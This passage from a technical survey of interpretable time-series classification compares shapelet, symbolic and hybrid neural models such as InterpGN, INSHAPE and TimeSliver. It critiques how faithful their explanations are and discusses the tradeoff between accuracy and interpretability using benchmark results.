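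Their model also learns the length of each shapelet and a weight for each channel, although *Channel masking for multivariate time series shapelets* (2017) had already added learned channel weights to LTS. On one-second recordings of ten spoken words, the full model reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for ordinary learned shapelets, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. People can also listen to the shapelets, and the one for "left" sounds like "eft".

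The channel weights are harder to interpret. The 40 channels are cepstral coefficients, and the weights were large for the first 15. These describe the broad shape of a sound's spectrum, not its low frequencies, so the large weights don't support Kidger and colleagues' interpretation that low frequencies matter most.

### A shapelet as a convolutional filter

A convolutional filter slides along a series as a shapelet does, but at each position it computes a dot product, multiplying matching points and adding up the results. Expanding the squared distance between a shapelet s and a stretch x shows how the two are related:

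‖s − x‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 s·x

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values of x. For the shapelet 0, 2, 0 and the three stretches of the earlier series, the formula gives the same distances as before.

| Stretch | Dot product s·x | ‖s‖² + ‖x‖² | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 3 | 0 | 4 + 10 | 14 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 6 | 4 + 9 | 1 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 + 9 | 13 |

Finding the smallest distance is therefore the same as finding the largest value of a corrected dot product:

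minⱼ ‖s − xⱼ‖² = −2 maxⱼ [ s·xⱼ − (‖s‖² + ‖xⱼ‖²)/2 ]

*Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2016) pointed out this connection. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Kernels Can Be the Best Shapelets*, stated it as a theorem and built the correction into a convolutional layer called ShapeConv.

The correction matters when stretches differ in magnitude. If a series contains both 0, 2, 0 and 0, 5, 0, their dot products with the shapelet 0, 2, 0 are 4 and 10. An ordinary filter therefore responds more strongly to the taller peak, although the smaller one matches the shapelet exactly. If the program z-normalises every stretch, ‖x‖² is the same everywhere, and the largest dot product and the smallest distance occur at the same position.

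AI-PR-CNN and its later version use the uncorrected dot product, but Wang and colleagues draw each shapelet where its Euclidean distance to the series is smallest, because people understand that distance best. The picture may therefore show a different part of the series from the one that produced the filter's response.

A one-layer convolutional network with max pooling and a linear classifier is almost the same model as LTS. Whether such a model is interpretable depends on whether its filters resemble patterns a person recognizes and whether the rest of the network is simple, not on whether the filters are called shapelets.

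*Bake off redux* (2023) reports that the results of ROCKET, which uses random convolutional filters, correlate negatively with those of shapelet methods. It describes the main difference as where the patterns come from, since shapelets are taken from the training data and filters can contain any numbers. By that criterion, the shapelets in LTS are filters, because gradient descent can give them values that don't appear in the training data.

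ShapeConv adds two penalties, one that keeps shapelets close to real stretches of the series and one that keeps them different from each other. For classification, it sets the initial shapelets by dividing the series of each class into equal parts and averaging the stretches within each part. On 25 UCR datasets, its average accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 83.8% from a random start and 83.2% for LTS. Most of its advantage over LTS therefore seems to come from the initialization.

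But averages can also create unrealistic shapes. The average of 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2, 0 is 0, 1, 1, 0, a low plateau that occurs in neither series. Lee and colleagues similarly complain that shapelets meant to describe a whole class are often too smooth.

On Gun-Point, ShapeConv and LTS were both almost perfectly accurate, but Qu and colleagues found that the LTS shapelets fitted neither class well. ShapeConv's two shapelets matched the actor drawing the gun and putting it back. In the video, the researchers saw a clear pause as the gun came out of the holster, but not when the actor only pointed a finger.

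Their medical example is weaker. They trained a larger model, with 2,688 shapelets, to detect seizures in recordings of brain activity. They plotted a few of the shapelets, and some of those resembled textbook waveforms. With so many shapelets, a few matches could easily be coincidence.

ShapeConv also passes its distances to a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can combine them in complicated ways, so a person can look at the shapelets but can't easily follow how they lead to the label. Replacing this network with a separately trained support vector machine lowered the average accuracy to 85.4%.

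### Less important segments that still count

In *Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to keeping only the best shapelets, because the discarded ones may contain useful information. Their model, SoftShape, scores the segments of a series, keeps the important ones and compresses the rest. Several small neural networks then learn patterns within and between the segments. Liu and colleagues report that SoftShape is more accurate than the leading methods and gives interpretable results.

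Lee and colleagues, who developed the rival model INSHAPE, reply that the segments SoftShape treats as less important still contribute to the prediction, so a reader can't tell which patterns are responsible for it. If SoftShape divides an ECG into ten segments and marks three as important, electrical noise in one of the other seven could change the label, and the three marked segments wouldn't show the cause.

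The objection is correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much the compressed segments affect the label. A developer could measure this by occluding those segments. If the label rarely changed, the highlighted segments would be a reasonable summary, though no longer a complete explanation.

### Reading weights and matches

In a shapelet model with a linear classifier, each shapelet's contribution to the logit is its weight multiplied by a measure of the match. Models use different measures, which changes how to read the result. In this table, the presence of the shape always favours the class, and the match score is exp(−distance²), which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one.

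| Number that describes the match | Weight | Contribution at distance 0.1 | Contribution at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, as in LTS | −2 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Logarithm of the distance, as in Kidger and colleagues' model | −2 | 4.6 | −2.2 |
| Match score | 2 | 1.98 | 0.0002 |

When match scores replace plain distances, the largest contributions come from shapes that the series contains rather than shapes it lacks. This is closer to how people give reasons.

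Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, use match scores in the shapelet part of a larger model and suggest two ways to interpret that part. Globally, a positive weight for a class means series in that class should contain the shape, and a negative weight means they shouldn't. Locally, the shapes with the largest product of weight and match score explain a prediction. On ECG200, their model associates a downward trend with ischaemia and an upward trend with normal beats. The abnormal beats in ECG200 are actually early beats, so the downward trend isn't evidence of ischaemia.

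"Should contain" is also too strong because the model adds up the contributions of all the shapes, so a series can lack one and still get the label if the others outweigh it. The number of shapes makes this hard to check. For one series in a dataset of car outlines, Wang and colleagues counted about 90 shapelets with a positive contribution and 140 with a negative one, but their figure shows only three of each. A method presented at ENBIS (2026), a European statistics conference, tries to reduce redundancy by selecting shapelets that predict the class but depend only weakly on each other.

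The absence of a shape is hard to show as evidence. Suppose a shapelet has a weight of 1.5 for the ischaemic class and −1.5 for the normal class. A perfect match raises the ischaemic logit by 3 relative to the normal one. If the shape is missing, both contributions are zero, so a list of the largest contributions omits the shapelet, even if the missing shape is why the model classifies the trace as normal. To find this reason, a reader has to check how the label would change if the shape were present.

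A shape missing from the series also can't be drawn on the curve, so Wang and colleagues draw negative shapelets separately. They say these are by definition far from the series, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Under that formula, a shapelet is negative if a stronger response would lower the score for the class, whether or not the shape is present. A doctor needs to see how closely the shapelet matches as well as its sign, because a shape that is present and counts against ischaemia is different evidence from one that is missing.

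## Neural networks with a shapelet or symbolic component

A linear classifier over shapelets is readable, but a deep network is often more accurate. Several research groups have tried to achieve both by joining a network to a readable component. How much of the combined model a person can still follow depends on where the network is placed. InterpGN places it beside a shapelet model, INSHAPE places it after a step that selects segments, and TimeSliver uses it to compute features that are combined with symbol counts.

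### InterpGN: a network beside a shapelet model

Wen and colleagues designed InterpGN (Interpretability Gated Network), which passes the same series to two classifiers, the linear shapelet model from the previous section and a black-box fully convolutional network.

The shapelet model learns ten shapelets for each of six lengths on every channel. Its match score is the one from the previous section with an adjustable scale, ε:

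match score = max over positions of exp( −(ε × distance)² )

The default ε is 1, and a larger ε makes the score fall faster as the match gets worse. A linear layer sums the weighted scores into one logit per class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities p.

InterpGN uses these probabilities to work out how confident the shapelet model is. With C classes, the formula is

gate = (C × Σ p² − 1) / (C − 1)

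The gate is 0 if all classes are equally likely and 1 if one class has probability 1. For two classes at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.04. The same top probability gives a higher gate value when there are more classes. If one of ten classes has 0.6 and the other nine share the rest equally, the gate is 0.31.

The final logits are a mixture:

logits = gate × shapelet logits + (1 − gate) × network logits

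Suppose the shapelet model gives an ECG a 90% probability of being ischaemic. Its logit for "ischaemic" is then 2.20 higher than its logit for "normal", and multiplying by the gate reduces this lead to 1.41. The network's logits have a weight of 0.36, so the network reverses the label if its own lead for "normal" is more than 3.91, which corresponds to a probability above 98%. A doctor who reads only the shapelets would then see good reasons for "ischaemic", although the combined model's label is "normal".

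Users can avoid this by setting a threshold for the gate, above which InterpGN ignores the network. They can then tell whether a prediction comes from shapelets alone or from a mixture of shapelets and the network. The default threshold is 1, which the gate can't exceed, so the main results all include the network. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced average accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points, which seems a small loss for knowing which predictions have a complete explanation.

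### What the shapelets contribute to InterpGN

On the 30 UEA datasets, InterpGN averaged 76.0% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the shapelet model alone and 74.6% for the convolutional network. It matched or beat the convolutional network on 23 datasets. The shapelet model's average gate weight was 0.441, so the black-box convolutional network had more than half the weight.

Individual datasets differ widely from that average. On a dataset of spoken Arabic digits, the gate averaged 0.959, and the shapelet model alone was 99.4% accurate. On a handwriting dataset, the gate averaged only 0.022, so InterpGN was in practice a black box. The shapelet model alone was 35.7% accurate on that dataset, while InterpGN and the convolutional network both reached about 61%.

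Wen and colleagues also varied ε. A larger value forces the shapelets to resemble real data more closely but makes the shapelet model less accurate.

| ε | Shapelet model alone | InterpGN | Average gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 76.0% | 0.441 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 75.0% | 0.263 |
| 10 | 41.5% | 75.2% | 0.118 |

The shapelet model lost 31 percentage points of accuracy, while InterpGN lost less than one because it relied on its neural network instead. InterpGN's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its shapelets are good, and a user has to look at the gate to see how much a prediction relied on the network.

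Even the gate can mislead, because it measures confidence, not correctness. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with PatchTST, the transformer that cuts a series into patches. On a traffic dataset with seven classes, the average gate value was 0.980 but the accuracy was 20.6%, so a user who trusted the gate wouldn't have noticed the problem. The shapelet model reached 85.1% on the same data when trained alone, which means something went wrong in the joint training.

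The shapelet model's size is another difficulty. A single-channel dataset with two classes, such as ECG200, needs 60 shapelets and 120 weights, while a UEA heartbeat dataset with 61 channels needs 3,660 shapelets. Training includes a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. At the default penalty strength, about 41% of weights stayed above 0.1 in absolute value. With a penalty 100 times stronger, only 6% did, and the shapelet model's average accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.1%. At those rates, someone interpreting the ECG200 model would have about seven weights to read instead of 49.

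To test faithfulness, Wen and colleagues set each shapelet's match score to zero and checked whether the class probability fell most for the shapelets with the largest weights. The correlation between weight and drop in probability was above 0.5 on most datasets. This is a weak test, because setting a score to zero in a linear model changes the logit by exactly the weight times the score. The test also leaves out the neural network.

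### Predicting survival in intensive care

Wen and colleagues also applied InterpGN to MIMIC-III. They used nine measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure, from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict who would survive. Most patients in the database survived, so the researchers sampled 1,500 survivors and 1,500 patients who died.

| Measure | Shapelet model | Convolutional network | InterpGN |
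|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.8% | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| Survivors the model recognised | 65.7% | 63.4% | 56.9% |
| Predictions of survival that were right | 65.9% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| F1 score for survival | 0.657 | 0.675 | 0.657 |

InterpGN had the highest accuracy but correctly classified the fewest survivors. Since the two groups were the same size, its accuracy implies that it correctly classified about 84% of the patients who died, compared with 75% for the convolutional network and 66% for the shapelet model. A hospital most concerned about failing to identify patients who will die would prefer InterpGN, but one with few staff to follow up false alarms might not.

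The published explanations for two patients come from the shapelet model. Wen and colleagues write that the first patient died "due to" a falling heart rate, rising blood pressure and a drop in oxygen saturation. These patterns explain the shapelet model's prediction but don't establish why the patient died. In InterpGN, they would explain only part of the prediction.

### INSHAPE: a network after a choice of segments

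INSHAPE cuts each series into segments, sets all but a few of them to zero and predicts the label from the result. Lee and colleagues use a change-point algorithm to cut the series where its behaviour changes. A small transformer, the selector, then gives each segment separately a probability of being kept. InceptionTime, a deep convolutional network, predicts the label.

The change-point algorithm, called PELT, looks for the cuts that minimise

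Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of cuts)

A segment's cost is low if its values are similar. Suppose the cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, and the series is 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. Without a cut, the mean is 3 and the cost is 24. A cut in the middle lowers the cost to zero but adds β, so it is worth making if β is below 24. Each further cut would add another β without lowering the cost.

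The segmentation algorithm doesn't use the class labels, so it can split an important pattern. The choice of algorithm still greatly affected accuracy, which averaged 86.8% on 18 UCR datasets with PELT and at most 79.9% with fixed-length segments.

Training adjusts the selector and InceptionTime together. The loss combines the classification error with a penalty for keeping too much of the series, so the selector learns to keep only the parts that help classification.

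On all 128 UCR datasets, INSHAPE averaged 84.05% accuracy, keeping an average of 2.4 segments that covered 49% of the series. InterpGN's shapelet model reached 73.75%, and the complete InterpGN reached 79.88%. SoftShape, which compresses the less important segments instead of discarding them, reached 84.00%, so discarding them did not lower accuracy in this comparison. On the 30 UEA datasets, INSHAPE's lead over InterpGN's shapelet model was much smaller, 74.3% to 72.8%, and their average ranks were almost identical.

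These UCR figures are not comparable with most published ones. Lee and colleagues merged each dataset's training and test sets and used 60% of the recordings for training, which gives Gun-Point 120 training recordings instead of the usual 50. They compared INSHAPE with other shapelet models but not with InceptionTime on the complete series, so the loss in performance from discarding half the data remains unknown.

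INSHAPE can use relations between patterns that a list of separate distances leaves out. Lee and colleagues showed this with two artificial datasets in which every series contains two peaks of 11 points. In one dataset, the class depends on whether the upward or the downward peak comes first. In the other, it depends on how far apart the peaks are. Four shapelet models restricted to patterns of 11 points scored between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. They can reach 100% with shapelets long enough to span both peaks, but then the reader can't tell which part of the shapelet matters.

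The drawback is that InceptionTime is a black box. If INSHAPE keeps the main spike of a heartbeat and the bump after it, a doctor knows that the values elsewhere had no direct effect on the label, which a heat map can't guarantee. On ECG5000, a dataset with five types of heartbeat, typical INSHAPE segments lay in or near the main spike, where cardiologists would look, which makes the explanation plausible. But as with a heat map, the doctor still doesn't know what the network did with those segments.

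### How much of a series the shapelets cover

A shapelet model looks selective when a few of its shapelets are drawn over a curve. Lee and colleagues measured how selective such models are by placing each shapelet at its best match in every UCR test series and calculating the share of time points that at least one shapelet covered. They calculated this share for each model's three most important shapelets and for its complete set. ShapeNet, one of the models, selects shapelets by clustering and passes the shapelet distances to a support vector machine.

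| Model | Coverage, top three | Accuracy, top three | Coverage, all | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 65% | 40% | 99% | 63% |
| ShapeNet | 58% | 34% | 89% | 72% |
| InterpGN's shapelet model | 68% | 42% | 98% | 74% |

When all their shapelets are used, the older models highlight between 89% and 99% of a series, so a reader learns almost nothing about where to look. Three shapelets are easier to read, but they don't account for the model's accuracy. This is good evidence against the common practice of presenting two or three shapelets from a large model as its explanation.

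The figures for the complete sets probably overstate the problem, because the measure counts even poor matches as covered, though these hardly affect the label in InterpGN's shapelet model. A fairer measure would weight each stretch by its contribution. Measuring accuracy with only the top three is also a harsh test, because the models had learned their weights for the full set.

INSHAPE's own coverage of 49% is lower but not small. A doctor would still have half of the trace to interpret.

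### When the selection gives away the label

A model that chooses segments and then predicts from them can develop the combinatorial shortcut that Bai and colleagues found in attention, where the choice itself signals the class. Suppose ischaemic traces contain an oddly shaped segment in the middle. The selector could drop that segment and keep a flat one from the start of the trace. The second network would then label the trace ischaemic because the middle segment is missing, and the explanation would show the doctor only the flat segment.

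*Have We Learned to Explain* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined how methods of this kind can encode predictions in their explanations. According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), the 2021 paper showed that the choice of features can pass the prediction to the second network, which then performs unrealistically well whether or not the features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which adds noise to the selection during training so that the second network can't learn to rely on patterns in the selector's choices.

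INSHAPE is vulnerable to this problem because it replaces discarded segments with zeros and leaves the others in place, so InceptionTime's input shows where the gaps are. A code is harder to learn, however, because the selector scores each segment without using the rest of the series, and because INSHAPE randomly samples which segments to keep during training, using the selector's probabilities. This randomness resembles the noise in REAL-X, but it disappears as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

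In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, with the largest penalty on cuts, INSHAPE kept an average of 0.94 segments per series, so it must have kept none for some series. InceptionTime then received only zeros, so it gave all such series in a dataset the same label, whatever their original values. The average accuracy in this setting was 79.0%. At the recommended penalty, INSHAPE kept 2.7 segments on average, so empty selections are presumably rarer.

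Lee and colleagues also replaced each kept segment with the most similar typical shape from the training data and left the gaps unchanged. Accuracy on the 18 datasets was 81.5%, compared with 86.8% for the original segments. They take the result as evidence that the typical shapes preserve the important information. But accuracy would also have stayed high if the gaps indicated the label. Filling the kept segments with noise would separate the two explanations, because any accuracy above chance would then come from the gaps. They don't report such a test.

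### TimeSliver: symbols multiplied by learned features

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, use symbols and a network together in every part of the series. Their model has five steps.

1. Divide the series into overlapping windows of equal length.
2. Assign each measurement to a bin according to its height, much as SAX assigns letters, and calculate what fraction of each window falls into each bin. The table of fractions is Z, with one row per window.
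3. Use a convolutional layer to turn each window into a few learned features. The table of features is Q, also with one row per window.
4. Multiply the two tables, P = ZᵀQ.
5. Use a linear layer to turn the entries of P into logits.

The entry of P for bin i and feature j adds up one product per window:

Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Zₖᵢ × Qₖⱼ

If wᵢⱼ is the weight of that entry for a class, the logit is the sum of all the wᵢⱼPᵢⱼ, apart from any constant. It therefore splits exactly into one contribution per window:

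contribution of window k = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ × Zₖᵢ × Qₖⱼ

Suppose there are two windows, two bins and one learned feature. The weight is −1 for the low bin and 3 for the high bin.

| Window | Fraction low | Fraction high | Learned feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

The logit is 3.5, and nearly all of it comes from the second window. A reader can see that this window is half low and half high, but not what the 4 stands for, because it comes from a filter that nobody has interpreted. Real models have 12 to 36 such features. TimeSliver shows exactly how much each window contributes, but not which pattern in the window is responsible.

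Pandey and colleagues rescale these contributions to produce the published scores, so that windows with large but irrelevant values don't dominate. For each combination of bin and feature, the program separates positive from negative contributions and divides each by the largest of the same sign across the windows. In the example, the second window then scores 3 for the class and 1 against, and the first scores 0.25 against, for a net total of 1.75 instead of 3.5. Leaving out the division lowered agreement with the right answer only slightly, so a user who wants scores that add up could omit it with little loss.

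### TimeSliver on data with known answers

Pandey and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods and a random baseline on four artificial datasets. In FreqSum, two of six channels each contain a short sine wave, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold. In the two SeqComb datasets, one with a single channel and one with several, the class depends on whether each of two stretches rises or falls. In LowVar, it depends on a stretch with unusually little variation. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the scores pick out exactly the planted stretches.

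| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, one channel | SeqComb, several channels | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Attention weights | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Attention weights with gradients | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

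Raw attention weights did no better than chance at locating the planted information. The transformer they came from had found that information, since it classified 95% of the FreqSum series and all of the others correctly. This is some of the clearest evidence on time series that an attention heat map can be useless even when the network classifies every series correctly.

TimeSliver's lead is harder to interpret because the methods explained different networks. Pandey and colleagues applied integrated gradients and TimeX++ to a convolutional network, the attention methods to a transformer, and TimeSliver's scores to TimeSliver itself. If the convolutional network needed only part of a planted stretch, a faithful attribution map for that network would have scored badly.

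When Pandey and colleagues used raw values instead of binned measurements, agreement with the planted stretches fell by an average of 17%, while accuracy stayed the same. But SFA, whose Fourier letters a person can't read from the curve, worked almost as well as the simple bins on FreqSum, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.94. The symbols seem to help by removing differences in scale, whether or not anyone understands them.

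### TimeSliver on real data

In real recordings, the informative time points are not known in advance. Pandey and colleagues therefore kept only the time points each method scored highest, set the rest to zero, and retrained four types of network on the result. If a method finds the informative points, the retrained networks should be accurate even when few points are kept. With up to 20% of the points kept, average accuracy on brain recordings from sleeping people was 72.6% for TimeSliver and 71.2% for integrated gradients. On recordings for diagnosing machine faults, it was 75.0% for TimeSliver and 73.8% for integrated gradients. These differences of 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points are much smaller than TimeSliver's advantage on artificial data.

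Some of these results look too good. Averaged over all amounts of masking, the sleep networks that used TimeSliver's scores were 84% accurate, but the same four types of network were only 68% to 78% accurate on complete recordings. Pandey and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on complete data to segments that count against the correct class. Another possible explanation is that the pattern of zeros carries information about the label, as it can with a leaking selector. TimeSliver calculates its scores for a particular class, so the choice of points may differ between classes even where the values are uninformative. Integrated gradients averaged 83%, so TimeSliver isn't the only method affected.

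As a classifier, TimeSliver had an average accuracy of 75.6% on 26 UEA datasets, compared with 74.3% for InceptionTime, 73.7% for InterpGN and 70.5% for InterpGN's shapelet model. Its lead over InceptionTime depends on two very small datasets, with 15 test series each, where it was ahead by 51 and 25 percentage points. These two results add about 2.9 points to its average relative to InceptionTime's, more than its whole 1.3-point lead, so the ranking of the two could easily change with different data. InceptionTime was clearly better on motion data and TimeSliver on electrical signals from the body.

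A sum over windows is also limited because the contribution of one window can't depend on what happens in a distant one. Pandey and colleagues tested this with artificial series whose label depends on products of values from opposite ends. TimeSliver reached 76%, about the same as a convolutional network. They attribute this result to a fully connected network after P, but their equations describe a single linear layer. If that network has a hidden layer, the output no longer divides exactly into contributions from each window, and the scores become another approximation.

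### Explaining a black box in shapelets

Shapelets can also explain a network that doesn't use them. *ShapeX* learns its shapelets by training a small separate classifier on the class labels. Extra terms in the loss keep the shapelets close to real stretches of the data and different from one another. *ShapeX* then calculates SHAP scores for the stretches of a new series that match the shapelets.

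SHAP requires hiding some of the stretches, which ShapeX does by replacing each one with a straight line between its two ends, so 2, 9, 4 becomes 2, 3, 4. This avoids the sudden jumps that zeros would create, though the improvement was small. On the ECG benchmark that treats the main spike as the correct answer, ShapeX scored 0.723 with the line and 0.709 with zeros, compared with 0.660 for TimeX++. The choice of shapelets mattered far more, as the score fell to 0.240 without the term that keeps them close to real data.

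ShapeX's shapelets come from the labels rather than from the black box, which limits what it can find. Suppose a network recognises ischaemic traces by the electrical hum of one hospital's equipment. If no shapelet resembles the hum, ShapeX never tests it and can credit only stretches that match a shapelet. The paper calls its scores causal in the sense that hiding a stretch changes the network's output. This use of the word is reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean that the stretch causes the illness.

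Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, warn of a related problem. A shapelet model trained to imitate a black box may describe the data and not the black box. Implet therefore starts from an attribution of the trained network, such as integrated gradients, and cuts out stretches where the scores are high. It gives the stretch from point l to point r the value

Σ |attribution| + 0.1 × (number of points)

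and keeps it if the total is at least 1. A second step groups similar stretches from many series and shows a typical example of each group.

The rule as published is flawed because it always selects the longest stretch allowed, which can be up to half the series. It picks the end point with the highest total, and adding a point can never lower the total. The software presumably does something that the formula leaves out. Implet also depends on accurate attribution, which Meng and colleagues state as their core assumption. If integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to a point because it equals the baseline, Implet won't correct this.

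ShapeX and Implet can present the same kind of explanation as a shapelet classifier, such as a short pattern drawn over an ECG. Ye and Keogh's tree uses the distance to that pattern to assign the label, whereas the networks that ShapeX and Implet explain assign labels without using the shapelets these methods compute.

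## What interpretability by design costs in accuracy

Many researchers expect a readable model to be less accurate, and hybrids such as InterpGN add a neural network for that reason. Zhao and colleagues describe a "tradeoff dilemma" between performance and interpretability in shapelet learning. The reasoning is that a person can follow only a few meaningful features, and a few features can express fewer distinctions than a network with half a million parameters. If the classes differ in a way that none of the features captures, the readable model will misclassify some series.

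Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. The claim is mainly about structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. On such data, logistic regression and short rule lists often perform about as well as deep networks. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

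Rudin also objects to testing on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains, for which Rudin gives no figure, came from noticing faults in the data while reading the models, then correcting them. The objection also applies to the UCR archive, where researchers compare classifiers on data they rarely correct.

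### Many models that are almost equally good

There is also a mathematical argument that accurate simple models are likely to exist. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many different models describe the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose training loss is below a chosen threshold.

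*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of models that are accurate enough, should include simple models. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set contains four complex models at least 2δ apart, and everything within δ of each, then each has its own simple neighbour in the set, which gives at least four simple models.

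*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that the argument holds only if there is enough noise to make many models about equally good and the simple models can approximate the complex ones. Even then, the proof shows only that a good simple model exists, and finding it can be computationally very hard.

Time series meet these conditions only partly. Good shapelets are common, as the success of random search showed, so there is a Rashomon effect among shapelet models. But a short shapelet tree may still be unable to approximate a deep network. The 37th value of a heartbeat is not a meaningful feature the way age is, so someone has to find a better description of the series first. Some UCR training sets also have fewer than 20 series. Very different models can fit so few examples perfectly, including models that use shapelets cut from pure noise, and many of them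 will fail on new data.

### The best symbolic and shapelet classifiers

*Bake off redux* is the broadest like-for-like comparison. In it, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall ran classifiers on 112 UCR datasets, splitting each into training and test data in 30 different ways.

| Classifier | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Ensemble of four ensembles or pipelines | 89.1% |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | Random convolutional filters | 88.4% |
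| Random dilated shapelet transform | Shapelets | 87.6% |
| H-InceptionTime | Deep networks | 87.6% |
| WEASEL 2.0 | Symbolic words | 87.4% |
| Shapelet transform | Shapelets | 86.4% |
| ResNet | Deep network | 83.3% |
| Nearest neighbour, DTW | Whole-series comparison | 75.6% |

The best shapelet classifier, the random dilated shapelet transform, was as accurate as the best deep networks and 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ensemble, HIVE-COTE. It beat the deep network H-InceptionTime on 58 datasets and lost on 51. HIVE-COTE's developers had used the UCR archive for years to decide which changes to keep, so Middlehurst and colleagues also collected 30 new datasets. On these, the shapelet classifier was not significantly worse than either of the two leading classifiers, although a comparison on 30 datasets can detect only fairly large differences.

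For *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst and colleagues ran all the classifiers themselves instead of copying published figures. The paper warns that many deep learning papers choose their final model by its accuracy on the test data, which inflates their reported accuracy. The random dilated shapelet transform and WEASEL 2.0 also have a weakness that accuracy doesn't measure. Their final classifier gives a label without a probability, so a doctor can't tell a confident prediction from a doubtful one.

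### The readable version and the accurate version

None of the leading classifiers in the table is simple enough for a person to follow. The random dilated shapelet transform uses 30,000 features by default. WEASEL 2.0 uses between 30,000 and 70,000, and the letters in its words stand for Fourier coefficients. The older shapelet transform samples 10,000 candidate shapelets, keeps some of them, and passes their distances to a rotation forest. A hospital that chose one of these models for its accuracy would get shapelets or words, but not an explanation that anyone could work through.

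Le Nguyen and colleagues made symbolic classification more accurate by combining many window lengths and both the SAX and Fourier alphabets. On the 85 datasets described earlier, the combined model was on average 9.7 percentage points more accurate than SAX-VSM. Fourier letters alone were not significantly more accurate than SAX letters when each classifier used a single fixed setting. The group had also tried a more flexible learning algorithm on one fixed SAX representation, but it was only about as accurate as SAX-VSM.

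That is a more realistic estimate of the accuracy loss than the 1.5 points in the bake-off, but it is still rough. SAX-VSM dates from 2013, so part of the gap may reflect later progress in methods. Rudin makes a similar complaint about comparisons between a 1984 decision tree algorithm and a 2018 deep network. A SAX-VSM model can also contain thousands of words, so a model small enough to follow by hand might lose more accuracy.

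### Accuracy against the number of patterns

Guillaume and colleagues varied four settings of the random dilated shapelet transform on 40 datasets. The number of shapelets mattered most, and performance improved noticeably with more than 10,000 of them. Their paper reports this as average ranks, so readers can't tell how much accuracy improved.

*RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) gives accuracies for a related method. It slides random convolutional filters along each series and records each filter's largest response and the share of positions where the response is positive. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables, then predicts the labels from these numbers.

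| Random filters | Features | Average accuracy on 103 UCR datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 87.4% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 88.7% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 89.4% |

The last 9,900 filters add 2.0 points, or about 0.0002 points each. Rudin proposes choosing a model by minimising

share of training errors + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, an extra term is worth including only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Nearly all of these filters remove far too little error to meet that standard.

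The 87% accuracy with 100 patterns suggests that a classifier can do well with far fewer patterns than the usual 10,000. It doesn't show that a person could read such a model, because the filters contain random numbers and TabPFN is a black box. In the INSHAPE experiments, existing models lost between 23 and 38 points when only their three most important shapelets were kept, although nobody retrained the models after the cut. Rudin cites a limit of about seven things that people can keep in mind at once. There is still no benchmark of models trained from the start to use five, ten or 20 patterns.

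Using an interpretable model for the final step, from features to label, can also lower accuracy. O'Rourke and colleagues compared a linear model with TabPFN, a transformer, giving each 10,000 random filters. The linear model is easier to follow because it adds up weighted features, but its average accuracy over 92 datasets was 88.2%, compared with 90.0% for TabPFN.

### Pretrained models

Since 2024, much of the competition has come from models pretrained on many collections of time series. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 methods on 128 UCR datasets by rank, where lower is better. The paper's own method, R2R, retrieves similar examples from a store of 100,000 series and combines them with a pretrained model fine-tuned on the new task.

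| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| R2R with UniShape | Pretrained, with retrieval | 3.01 |
| UniShape | Pretrained | 4.47 |
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Ensemble | 5.16 |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | Random filters | 6.27 |
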